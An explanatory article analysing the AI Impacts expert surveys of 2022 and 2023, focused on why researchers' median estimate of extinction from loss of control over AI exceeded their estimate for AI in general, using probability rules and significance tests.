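# AI researchers' estimates of extinction from loss of control and from AI in general: the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

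## The surveys and the wording of their extinction questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys people who publish research on artificial intelligence. The questions cover when machines will match humans at various kinds of work, how quickly the field will move, and whether the results will be good or bad for humanity. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

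In 2022 AI Impacts began asking researchers directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent and similarly grave loss of humanity's power over its future. Different respondents got different versions of the question. One version named AI advances in general as the cause, and the median answer was 5%. Another named human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The 2023 survey found the same pattern in a much larger group. Taken at face value, researchers rated disaster from loss of control as more likely than disaster from AI in general, which includes loss of control. Interpreting that result requires knowing who got which question and its exact wording.

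### Why AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article that reports both surveys, argue that AI researchers are worth asking because they know the technology and have watched it develop, so they can make educated guesses about where it is going. But the article cautions that these researchers are not experts in forecasting. They may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the political and economic factors that will also shape the outcome. The article calls their predictions "one important piece of the puzzle" and warns against treating them as a reliable guide to the truth.

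AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, adds two arguments. The first is that a survey can show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, even if every forecast in it is poor. People have often assumed that nobody in the field does, which would be reassuring if it were true. The second is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about harms and benefits, and Grace would rather have the open guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

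The argument about reassurance rests on weaker assumptions about the data. Respondents must be sincere but need not be right, though their opinions must be stable enough to measure. The two versions of the extinction question cast doubt on that stability. If the typical estimate doubles when the question gets narrower, it is unclear which estimate reflects what respondents think.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

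For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so a list of conference authors is close to a list of active researchers. Another team wanted to survey the same people, so they were randomly split between the two projects. AI Impacts contacted approximately 4,271 people, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Between June 12 and August 3, 2022, 738 of them replied, some only in part.

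For the 2023 survey, the team added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML: ICLR, another machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences with a wider range of AI topics; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 did not work. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team first ran a small trial, offering about a thousand people $50 to take part and another thousand no payment. The group offered payment replied at a clearly higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. When the survey closed on October 24, 2023, 2,778 people had responded, or 15% of those with working addresses, compared with 17% of those contacted the year before.

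In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people signed two open letters warning about the dangers of AI, and governments started work on regulation.

Both questionnaires took around 15 minutes. To cover a lot of ground in that time, the team gave most questions to only a randomly chosen fraction of the respondents. It also wrote several versions of some questions to look for framing effects, which are changes in the answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its subject. These effects can be large. In 2023 the team asked some people how many years it would take until machines had an even chance of outdoing humans at every task, and asked others how probable this was by certain fixed dates. The even chance was 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second's.

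### The four questions

The overall-impact question is the oldest, dating from 2016, and served as a precedent for all three later rounds. Respondents first suppose that "HLMI will at some point exist". HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, means machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These range from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with three milder outcomes in between.

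The "e.g." made extinction only one example of the worst outcome, so a respondent who put 5% on that outcome might have been thinking of extinction, a worldwide dictatorship, or something terrible from which humanity would recover in a century. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added two questions that explicitly name extinction.

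In both questions, respondents give the probability that some cause will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control question, and the wording is otherwise identical.

The 2023 survey added a third version, the hundred-year question, which is the general question with a time limit at the end. The table shows each question's distinguishing words and the number of people who answered it.

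| Question | Distinctive words | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", supposing that HLMI will exist | 559 | 2,704 |
| General | "future AI advances" | 149 | 1,321 |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 655 |

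The three extinction questions all cover both human extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts explains that it wanted to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. The surveys do not define "disempowerment", so respondents must decide for themselves what would be as permanent and severe as extinction. This might include a world in which AI systems hold all the power and humans live on with no say in anything. Grace acknowledges that the answers therefore cannot be used to determine how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and that some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. She also suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may make respondents think of different causes.

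The general question does not specify how AI would cause the disaster. It therefore covers loss of control, where humans cannot direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems; misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to design a weapon; and anything else that a respondent would blame on progress in AI, such as a war that AI sets off. The control question covers only the first of these. Its wording replaces the general question's cause with another instead of adding a restriction, as in "AI advances causing extinction through a loss of control", which would mention both the broad event and the narrow one. A respondent who sees only the control question has to work out alone that it describes part of a broader event.

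The overall-impact question differs more from the other two because it asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist. Someone who doubts that it ever will can reasonably put 20% on an extremely bad outcome if it does, but only 10% on extinction from AI advances whether or not it does. So neither a gap between those two answers nor close agreement would show whether a respondent was consistent. The general and control questions don't include this supposition and differ only in the cause of extinction, so they are the pair to compare.

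### One extinction question per person

Each respondent got the overall-impact question and later at most one of the three questions that name extinction, so no one saw both the general question and the control question. In 2022 only part of the sample got an extinction question, split roughly evenly between the two versions. In 2023 nearly everyone got one. Of those who answered, half had the general question, a quarter the control question and a quarter the hundred-year question.

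The 5% figure for AI in general and the 10% figure for loss of control come from different people, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, as medical researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Randomly dividing a few thousand researchers produces groups that are similar in age, specialty, temperament and prior worry about AI, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the groups then give different answers, the difference comes from either the wording or chance. There would be many other possible explanations if AI Impacts had let people choose their question or had given each version to a different conference.

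Asking each person only one version also makes it easier to see the effect of the wording. Someone who sees both questions together will probably notice how they are related and adjust the second answer to fit the first, which would hide that effect. But readers can't tell how a given researcher divides the total risk between loss of control and everything else, because no researcher gave both figures.

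The extinction question came late in the questionnaire. In the 2022 form, as exported from AI Impacts' survey software, the overall-impact question is at step three of seven. The extinction block follows two sets of questions on AI safety and comes just before the questions about the respondent's background. The export does not preserve each person's path through the survey, so the printed order is only a guide. The team changed the order somewhat for 2023, but AI Impacts confirms the broad arrangement, in which extinction first came up on the third page, as the example in the overall-impact question, and the separate extinction question came at the end.

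By then, all respondents had already given a probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About half of the 2023 respondents had also rated how much eleven scenarios worried them, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe and dangerous groups using AI to engineer viruses. These earlier questions may well have influenced later answers, but they cannot easily explain a difference between the groups. The final random assignment was independent of the earlier ones, so each group included people who had seen every set of earlier questions.

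Grace and colleagues wrote the variants to learn which scenarios respondents expect and how much wording affects their answers. When two questions differ in both wording and substance, either could explain a difference in the answers. Here, a rule of probability helps to separate the two effects.

### Median, mean and standard deviation

Three statistical terms make the rule easier to apply to groups. Suppose five researchers give extinction probabilities of 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%.

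The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. At least half of the group gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. The mean is the ordinary average. The five answers add up to 80, so the mean is 16%. A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If the most pessimistic of the five had answered 93% instead of 63%, the mean would be 22% and the median would still be 5%. Neither figure is the group's "true" opinion, because the median can differ greatly from the answers at either end and the mean depends on how extreme those answers are.

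The standard deviation measures how widely the answers scatter around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and for these five researchers it is about 24 percentage points. A standard deviation larger than the mean, as here, is a sign of lopsided answers, since no one can answer below 0% but a few people can give very high answers.

### A special case cannot be likelier than the whole

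A traveller who sees a 10% chance of missing tomorrow's flight because of traffic must see at least a 10% chance of missing it for any reason, since other causes, such as oversleeping, can only add to the total.

The same holds for the two extinction questions. Future AI systems that humans cannot control will exist only if AI advances, so any extinction that results from them is also an extinction that results from AI advances. For one person, then,

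P(extinction from AI advances) = P(extinction from loss of control) + P(extinction from AI advances in some other way).

The last term can be zero but not negative. Someone who answered 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general would imply a probability of minus 5% for everything else. Psychologists call it a conjunction error when someone judges a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it.

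AI Impacts noticed the problem when it published the 2022 results, and described the control question as "more specific and thus necessarily less probable". "No more probable" would be exact, because a researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction only through loss of control can consistently give the same number to both questions. The probability for the hundred-year question should also be no higher than for the general question, since extinction within a century is one case of extinction at any time. The control and hundred-year questions can't be ranked against each other in this way, because neither event contains the other when one question limits the cause and the other limits the date.

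If the control question had drawn a lower median than the general question, the likely explanation would be that respondents had set aside some probability for misuse, war and other causes. Under a consistent reading of the two events, the control figure can be lower than the general figure or equal to it, but not higher. A higher control figure must therefore have another cause, such as the wording of the questions or chance differences in who answered each one.

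The rule that a general event is at least as probable as a special case of it strictly applies only to a single person's beliefs. But if the same people answer both questions and each follows the rule, the median for the general event cannot be lower than the median for the special case. In the ESPAI, different people answered the two questions, so AI Impacts observed that "there is no logical requirement that their answers cohere".

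That is logically correct, but AI Impacts draws inferences from one group to another elsewhere. In its methodological notes, it argues that if one random group puts the risk at 5% within a hundred years, the research community as a whole presumably puts it at 5% or more over all time. The inference is fair because each random group represents the whole community. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control should mean at least 10% for AI in general, but the median among those asked the general question was 5%. Unless random assignment happened to put the more worried researchers in the loss-of-control group in both surveys, the community's answers to the two questions are inconsistent.

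## What researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

In both years, the median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question. The table below gives these medians and the other statistics that AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues published. Its last column is the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, the two ends of the middle half of the answers. For the overall-impact question, the table covers only the probability that respondents gave to the worst of the five outcomes, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Standard deviations and interquartile ranges are in percentage points.

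| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 19 |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 29 |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| Overall-impact | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | not reported | not reported |
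| Overall-impact | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not reported | not reported |

### Two surveys with nearly the same answers

The general question had about nine times as many answers in 2023 as in 2022, and the control question about four times as many, but the median and interquartile range for each question did not change. The mean rose by half a percentage point for the general question and fell by about one percentage point for the control question. By contrast, Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys.

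Answers to the control question were higher than answers to the general question in both years. The median was twice as high each year. The mean was about a third higher in 2022 (4.8 percentage points) and about a fifth higher in 2023 (3.2 percentage points).

The upper quartile was also higher among people asked about loss of control than among those asked about AI in general. Grace and colleagues published only the widths of the interquartile ranges, but these are enough to estimate the upper quartiles. For the general question, the lower quartile must be between 0% and the median of 5%. The upper quartile is 19 points higher, so it lies between 19% and 24%. The same reasoning puts the upper quartile for the control question between 29% and 39%, which means that at least a quarter of the people asked that question answered 29% or more. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, the middle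 half of answers probably ran from 1% to 20% for the general question and from 1% to 30% for the control question.

The question limited to the next hundred years drew the same median as the general question and, as logic requires, a slightly lower mean, 14.4% against 16.2%. If the two groups held the same views, respondents on average placed almost nine-tenths of the total risk within the next century. Limiting the cause to loss of control should also have lowered the answers, but it raised them.

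### How four percentage points doubled the median

The share of respondents who gave high answers in 2023 was 47% for the general question, 51% for the control question and 41% for the hundred-year question. Grace and colleagues define a high answer as "a greater than 10% chance" in the text of the article, but as "10% or higher" in the caption to the matching figure.

Only the caption fits the median answer to the control question, which is exactly 10%. With 661 answers, the median is the 331st in order of size. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give the largest of the three shares more precisely as 51.4%, or about 340 people. If all 340 had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, so some of them must have answered exactly 10%. The wording elsewhere in the article is "at least", so the error is probably just careless wording.

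The median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the control question, although the two groups' answers differed little. Many people choose 5% or 10% and few choose 7%, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the other. Slightly under half of those asked the general question gave 10% or more, compared with slightly over half of those asked the control question. The medians would have been equal if about 40 of the 1,321 people asked the general question had said 10% instead of something lower. The control question's median would have dropped below 10% if ten of the 661 people asked it had said 5% instead of 10%.

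On the overall-impact question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median was 5% in both years. Because both shares were below half, the median stayed under 10% despite the ten-point drop. Another median doubled with only a four-point difference in the share.

In 2023, people asked about loss of control were a little more likely than those asked about AI in general to give an estimate of 10% or more, and their highest estimates were higher. It would be misleading to go further and say that researchers saw loss of control as twice as dangerous as AI in general. Whether chance could account for differences of this size depends on the number of answers.

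### Low medians and a long upper tail

For each of the three extinction questions, the mean is far above the median and the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The answers are lopsided in the same way as in the five-researcher example in the previous section, where most answers were low and one was very high.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers from 2023 to the general question, about the probability that AI would end humanity or permanently disempower it. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in twenty therefore answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or higher. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the standard deviation of the researchers'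 answers was five times that of the models'.

Nearly all of the 16.2% mean for the general question comes from the more worried half of the respondents. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so the lower half averaged between 0% and 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%.

"Researchers put the risk at 5%" (the median) and "researchers put the risk at 16%" (the mean) therefore describe the same answers. The mean is higher than most respondents' estimates, since 53% of them answered below 10%. The median is a better measure of what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean is more useful for pooling everyone's estimates, if it is acceptable for a worried minority to pull the result up.

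It is hard to know how literally to take the lowest answers. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for "tiny fractions of a percent". She adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. For example, if a quarter of all respondents had written 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only a quarter of a percentage point. The correction would matter more for estimating how many researchers dismiss the risk altogether, because a low answer could mean either "impossible" or "extremely unlikely".

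### The overall-impact question

AI Impacts has asked the overall-impact question since 2016. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The mean was 9% in 2016, according to AI Impacts, then 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. The 2022 mean stands out from the other two, so the drop in 2023 is not part of a longer decline in researchers' worry.

Respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome a lower average probability than those in 2022, and most of the difference went to milder outcomes. AI Impacts reports that the 2023 respondents on average gave 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral" and 18% to "on balance bad". Since 2022, "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" had each risen three points, and "extremely good" had fallen one.

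Some respondents who were optimistic overall still gave high estimates of disaster. In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

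Grace and colleagues note that the overall-impact answers are close to the extinction answers. They suggest that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" were probably thinking of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The medians are consistent with this, as were the means in 2022, at 14% for the overall-impact question and 15.7% for the general question. In 2023, however, the means were far apart, at 9% and 16.2%.

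In 2023, the overall-impact question drew the lower number, which is odd. Extinction is only one example of its worst outcome, and the question asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist, which most people would think makes an AI disaster more likely. The format may be one reason for the lower number. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to the worst one left less for the other four, while the general question asked for a single probability.

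Whatever the reason, these two means differ by about seven percentage points, more than double the difference between the general and control questions. Largely the same people gave both sets of answers, since nearly everyone in 2023 answered the overall-impact question and one of the extinction questions. Small changes in how AI Impacts asked about catastrophe could evidently move the average by several points, and the difference between the general and control questions is not large by that standard.

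### Differences by region and prior thought

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate for extinction of 10% among respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. The median was 5% among respondents in academia and also among those in industry.

Despite the regional difference, researchers educated in Asia were no more pessimistic than those educated in North America on the overall-impact question. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was the same, at 5%, and their median for an extremely good outcome was higher, at 15% against 10%. They also expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone else. They may have expected AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, but the medians alone are not enough to show that.

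There was a similar difference between people who had thought more and less about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who said they had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who answered "a little" or "very little". Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Grace and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

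These medians do not show whether the gap between answers to the general and control questions exists within each group. AI Impacts explains that the 5% for people who had thought little about the subject combines all versions of the extinction question, and Grace and colleagues give only one median for each of the other groups. Because the versions were assigned at random, their mix was about the same in every group, apart from chance, so it is unlikely to explain why one group's median is higher than another's.

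The article's appendix contains a much starker comparison on the overall-impact question, but it is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The first group's median would then have to be above 10%, but a different table in the appendix puts it at 5%.

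The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's overall results, in which only about 1,030 people gave 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome. It would mean that about 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject gave such an answer. Adding about 210 of the 621 who had thought little about it makes 1,000. That would leave at most a few dozen among the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought or had not said how much they had thought about it.

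Swapping the 71% with a 41% in the same table would resolve both problems. The table lists 41% as the share of the "thought a lot" group who gave more than 10% to an extremely *good* outcome. After the swap, the share worried about an extremely bad outcome would be 41% among people who had thought a lot, 34% among people who had thought little, and about 37% among the remaining respondents. This correction is an inference from the published numbers, but it replaces an implausible gap with a modest one, in line with the medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions.

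By most measures of seniority, senior researchers answered much like everyone else. Among all respondents to the overall-impact question, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with at least 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least twenty years in their current field.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent surveys of AI researchers in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The extinction medians in AI Impacts' FAQ end with 2023, and Kauk, writing in November 2026, still used the 2023 answers to represent expert opinion. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so the 2024 survey probably repeated the control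 question, but neither the FAQ nor Kauk gives a 2024 figure for it.

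## Whether the gap between the answers is chance

Commenting on the first results in August 2022, Grace called it weird that the median was higher for loss of control than for AI in general. She suggested that this might just be because different people were asked the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also listed noise as a possible cause, along with people's tendency to judge a vivid or typical story as more probable.

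Noise here means luck in the random assignment. Even if the wording didn't affect anyone's answer, more of the worried researchers could have landed by chance in the group asked about loss of control, making that group's answers higher. The likely size of such a gap can be calculated from the number of people in each group and how widely their answers vary. AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues published both, so the noise explanation can be tested.

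### Two randomised experiments

The test assumes that the wording did not affect who answered. If researchers who dismiss the risk had skipped the question about loss of control more often than the general one, their absence would have made the remaining answers higher, even without luck or a change in anyone's estimate.

The group sizes give no sign that any wording put people off answering, which would have left its group short. In 2023, 2,637 people answered one of the three extinction questions, and each group was within five people of an exact split into a half, a quarter and a quarter. Grace and colleagues excluded only two answers, which were below 0% or above 100%. In 2022 the groups had 149 and 162 members, about as even a split as coin tosses would produce.

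In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts gave people who had taken part in earlier surveys the same questions as before, instead of drawing new ones at random. But the extinction questions were new that year, so returning respondents had no earlier version to repeat.

The test works even if the respondents are not typical of their field. If only unusually worried researchers had replied, randomly dividing them between the wordings would still show how the wording affected their answers.

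### The difference between the means

The standard error of a mean measures how far the mean of a random group typically is from the mean of the population it was drawn from. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so a group four times as large has half the standard error. The standard error of the difference between two separate groups' means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

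Neither AI Impacts nor the journal article reports the calculation that follows, but it needs only their published counts, means and standard deviations. For 2022:

- General question: 22.1 / √149 = 1.81 points
- Control question: 26.2 / √162 = 2.06 points
- Difference: √(1.81² + 2.06²) = 2.74 points

The means were 15.7% and 20.5%, a difference of 4.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about two standard errors.

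The 2023 groups were much larger:

- General question: 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 points
- Control question: 26 / √661 = 1.01 points
- Difference: √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points

This time the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. The 3.2-point difference was smaller, but it was 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.7% of the time.

The usual way to combine two such results is to weight each by one over its squared standard error, which gives the more precise one more weight. The 2023 result gets 84% of the weight and the 2022 result gets 16%, so the combined difference is 0.84 × 3.2 + 0.16 × 4.8, or about 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1.

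| Survey | Control mean minus general mean | Standard error | Chance of a gap this large if wording had no effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.8 points | 2.7 | 8% | −0.6 to 10.2 |
| 2023 | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 0.7% | 0.9 to 5.5 |
| Combined | 3.5 points | 1.1 | 0.2% | 1.3 to 5.6 |

The last column gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For 2022 that range includes zero, so it was reasonable at the time for AI Impacts to suggest that the gap might be noise. The survey was too small to show whether it was. If the true gap is 3.5 points, a survey of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

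The 2023 survey makes chance a much weaker explanation for the gap. It had over six times as many answers to the two questions as the 2022 survey, and the gap was in the same direction. The sizes of the two gaps differ by 1.6 points, which is well within what chance would produce.

The calculation also favors chance as the explanation, because it assumes that the true difference is zero. Consistent respondents who also worried about misuse or war would give a lower number for extinction from loss of control than for extinction from AI in general. If other causes added even two points on average, chance would have to account for a deviation of 5.2 points (the observed 3.2 plus those two), which in 2023 would be more than four standard errors.

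### How far to trust the calculation

Nobody announced this test in advance, which is a reason for caution. Surveys with many questions allow many comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. The 2022 gap attracted attention because it was odd, so including it in the combined figure somewhat overstates the evidence. This objection applies less to the 2023 gap, because answers to the same two questions had already differed in the same direction in 2022. Even if the pair is treated as one of the three possible pairs of 2023 extinction questions, a standard correction multiplies the 0.7% by three, to about 2%.

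The answers are also lopsided, which could make the standard error less reliable. The standard error is a reliable guide when averages from repeated random groups would form a bell curve. With groups of at least 149 people and answers limited to between 0% and 100%, the averages nearly would, even though the individual answers don't. A bigger problem is that the mean doesn't show how many people account for the gap. If 30 of the 661 people asked the control question in 2023 had answered 70 points higher than they would have answered the general question, and everyone else had answered the same as they would have on the general question, the mean would have risen by 3.2 points. The gap could therefore come from a small minority with very high answers or from small shifts by many people.

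Grace and colleagues ran formal tests on other parts of the survey, but their appendices contain none for the extinction wordings. They compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers before comparing means. They also compared two versions of a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, one of which had an extra example about bias in AI. Welch's test, which compares means in much the same way as the calculation above, showed no significant difference, so changing a question's wording in this survey did not always significantly change the answers.

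The article charts the mean answers to the extinction questions, with bars extending one standard error to each side. The bars for the general and control questions do not overlap in either year, but bars of this kind can be separate even when chance remains a plausible explanation for the difference. For 2022, the general question's bar would reach up to 17.5% and the control question's down to 18.4%, yet the difference between the means falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

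A permutation test would be better, and the anonymised answers needed for it are public. It would shuffle the labels "general" and "control" among the respondents thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. This would mimic the original random assignment and would not assume a bell curve. An analyst could also check whether the two groups already differed by chance, because nearly everyone had answered the overall-impact question first. If the people later asked about loss of control had also given more pessimistic answers to that question, they were probably more worried from the start.

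The 2024 survey could provide a third comparison. If AI Impacts divided its 1,580 respondents as it did in 2023, and their answers varied as widely, the difference between the means would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, smaller than in 2022 but larger than in 2023.

### Why the medians exaggerate the gap

Grace also suggested that the median lay near a divide in the answers. This is more plausible than noise, as it explains why a modest difference looks like a doubling.

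A group's median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of its members answer 10% or more. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace considers what would happen if the least concerned people had dropped out or skipped the extinction questions. The true median would then be what now appears as the 45th percentile, the value with 45% of the answers below it. For the three versions combined, that value is still 5%, while the value at about the 55th percentile is 10%.

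The same kind of test works for the 2023 shares of people answering 10% or more, 47% for the general question and 51.4% for the control question. It uses the formula for the standard error of a share, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of answers:

- General question: √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321) = 1.4 points
- Control question: √(0.514 × 0.486 / 661) = 1.9 points
- Difference: √(1.4² + 1.9²) = 2.4 points

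The difference of 4.4 points is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time, or between 4% and 10%, depending on what the 47% was before rounding. This is weaker evidence than the means provide, because the test counts an answer of 10% the same as an answer of 90%, so it leaves out the part of the gap that comes from the high answers being higher.

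The medians are even weaker evidence that the wording mattered. Suppose it had no effect and 48.5% of researchers would answer 10% or more to either question, about the share in the two 2023 groups combined. With groups of the 2023 sizes, the median would still be below 10% for the general question and at least 10% for the question about loss of control in about one survey in five. The chance is slightly higher with groups of the 2022 sizes. The pattern would appear in both years only about 4% of the time, but the repetition of exactly 5% and 10% is weaker evidence than it seems.

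Even if the difference is real, a new survey might not find it. If the true share of researchers who would answer 10% or more to the control question is 51.4%, a random group of 661 would have a median below 10% about a quarter of the time. Equal medians in a future survey would therefore be weak evidence that the gap had closed.

The upper quartiles, probably 20% and 30%, may exaggerate the gap for the same reason, since both are popular round numbers.

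### Consistent answers could not produce a real reversal

If the gap is not due to chance, some researchers must be giving a higher estimate for the narrower question than they would give for the broader one, as a short proof shows.

Imagine asking every researcher in the population both questions. Call one person's answers *g* for AI in general and *c* for loss of control. If everyone is consistent, *c* is never higher than *g* for the same person. Now let *m* be the median of the general answers:

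1. At least half of the people have a *g* of *m* or less, by the definition of a median.
2. Each of those people has a *c* no higher than their own *g*, so their *c* is also *m* or less.
3. At least half of the people therefore have a *c* of *m* or less, so the median of the control answers cannot be higher than *m*.

For example, suppose five researchers answer the general question with 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, and the control question with 0%, 1%, 5%, 4% and 60%. The fourth researcher attributes more than half of the risk to other causes, and so ranks below the third on the control question. Even with this change in order, the median falls from 5% to 4%. It could not rise unless at least one researcher gave a higher answer to the control question than to the general one.

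The same argument applies to any other point in the ranking, such as the upper quartile. If everyone answered consistently, the mean and the share of answers at 10% or more could not be higher for the control question either. In 2023 all three measures were higher for that question, so using any of them instead of the median does not remove the inconsistency.

The proof applies to people who answer both questions, but the surveys compared separate random groups. Even if each person would answer consistently, two groups can differ in the wrong direction by chance. That difference should shrink towards zero, or reverse, as the groups grow. It shrank from 4.8 points in 2022 to 3.2 in 2023, but the uncertainty shrank faster.

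The inconsistent respondents can't be identified, but the data imply a minimum share. If 51.4% of researchers would give loss of control 10% or more, and only 47% would give AI in general that much, then at least 4.4% would give the first 10% or more and the second less than 10%. The true share could be much higher. If another 10% of researchers would give AI in general 10% or more but loss of control less, because they worry about misuse, the inconsistent group would have to be at least 14.4% to offset them. Even the minimum is uncertain, because the difference between 51.4% and 47% could be due to chance.

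The means put a similar limit on how inconsistent people are. An average excess of 3.5 points could come from one researcher in ten answering the control question 35 points too high, or from seven in ten answering it 5 points too high. The published summaries fit either pattern. Distinguishing the two would require asking the same people both questions, preferably some time apart.

Calling an answer "too high" assumes that respondents read the questions as intended. Some may have understood "future AI advances" more narrowly, or "human inability to control" more broadly, than the survey team did. Their answers could then be consistent under their own reading but conflict under the intended one. If the reversal is real, at least some respondents must have either misjudged the probabilities or interpreted the questions differently, and the proof does not show which.

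### The time limit lowered the answers

The hundred-year question is a useful comparison because almost the same number of people answered it and the control question. Its answers were lower than those to the general question, as they should be, since it is also a special case of that question.

The evidence that this difference is real is mixed. The means differ by 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.1, and chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. That share was about 41% for the hundred-year question, nearly six points lower than for the general question. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large only about 1% or 2% of the time.

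The hundred-year answers also make one chance explanation less likely. If the control group's answers were higher because the general group happened to contain unusually few worried people, the hundred-year group's answers should also have been higher than the general group's, but they were lower. If chance produced the 2023 reversal, it probably did so mainly by putting unusually worried people in the control group.

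General carelessness also doesn't explain these results well. Respondents who ignored the details of the question would have given about the same answers to all three versions, but the answers were lower when the question limited the date and higher when it limited the cause.

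## Why a narrower question can draw a higher probability

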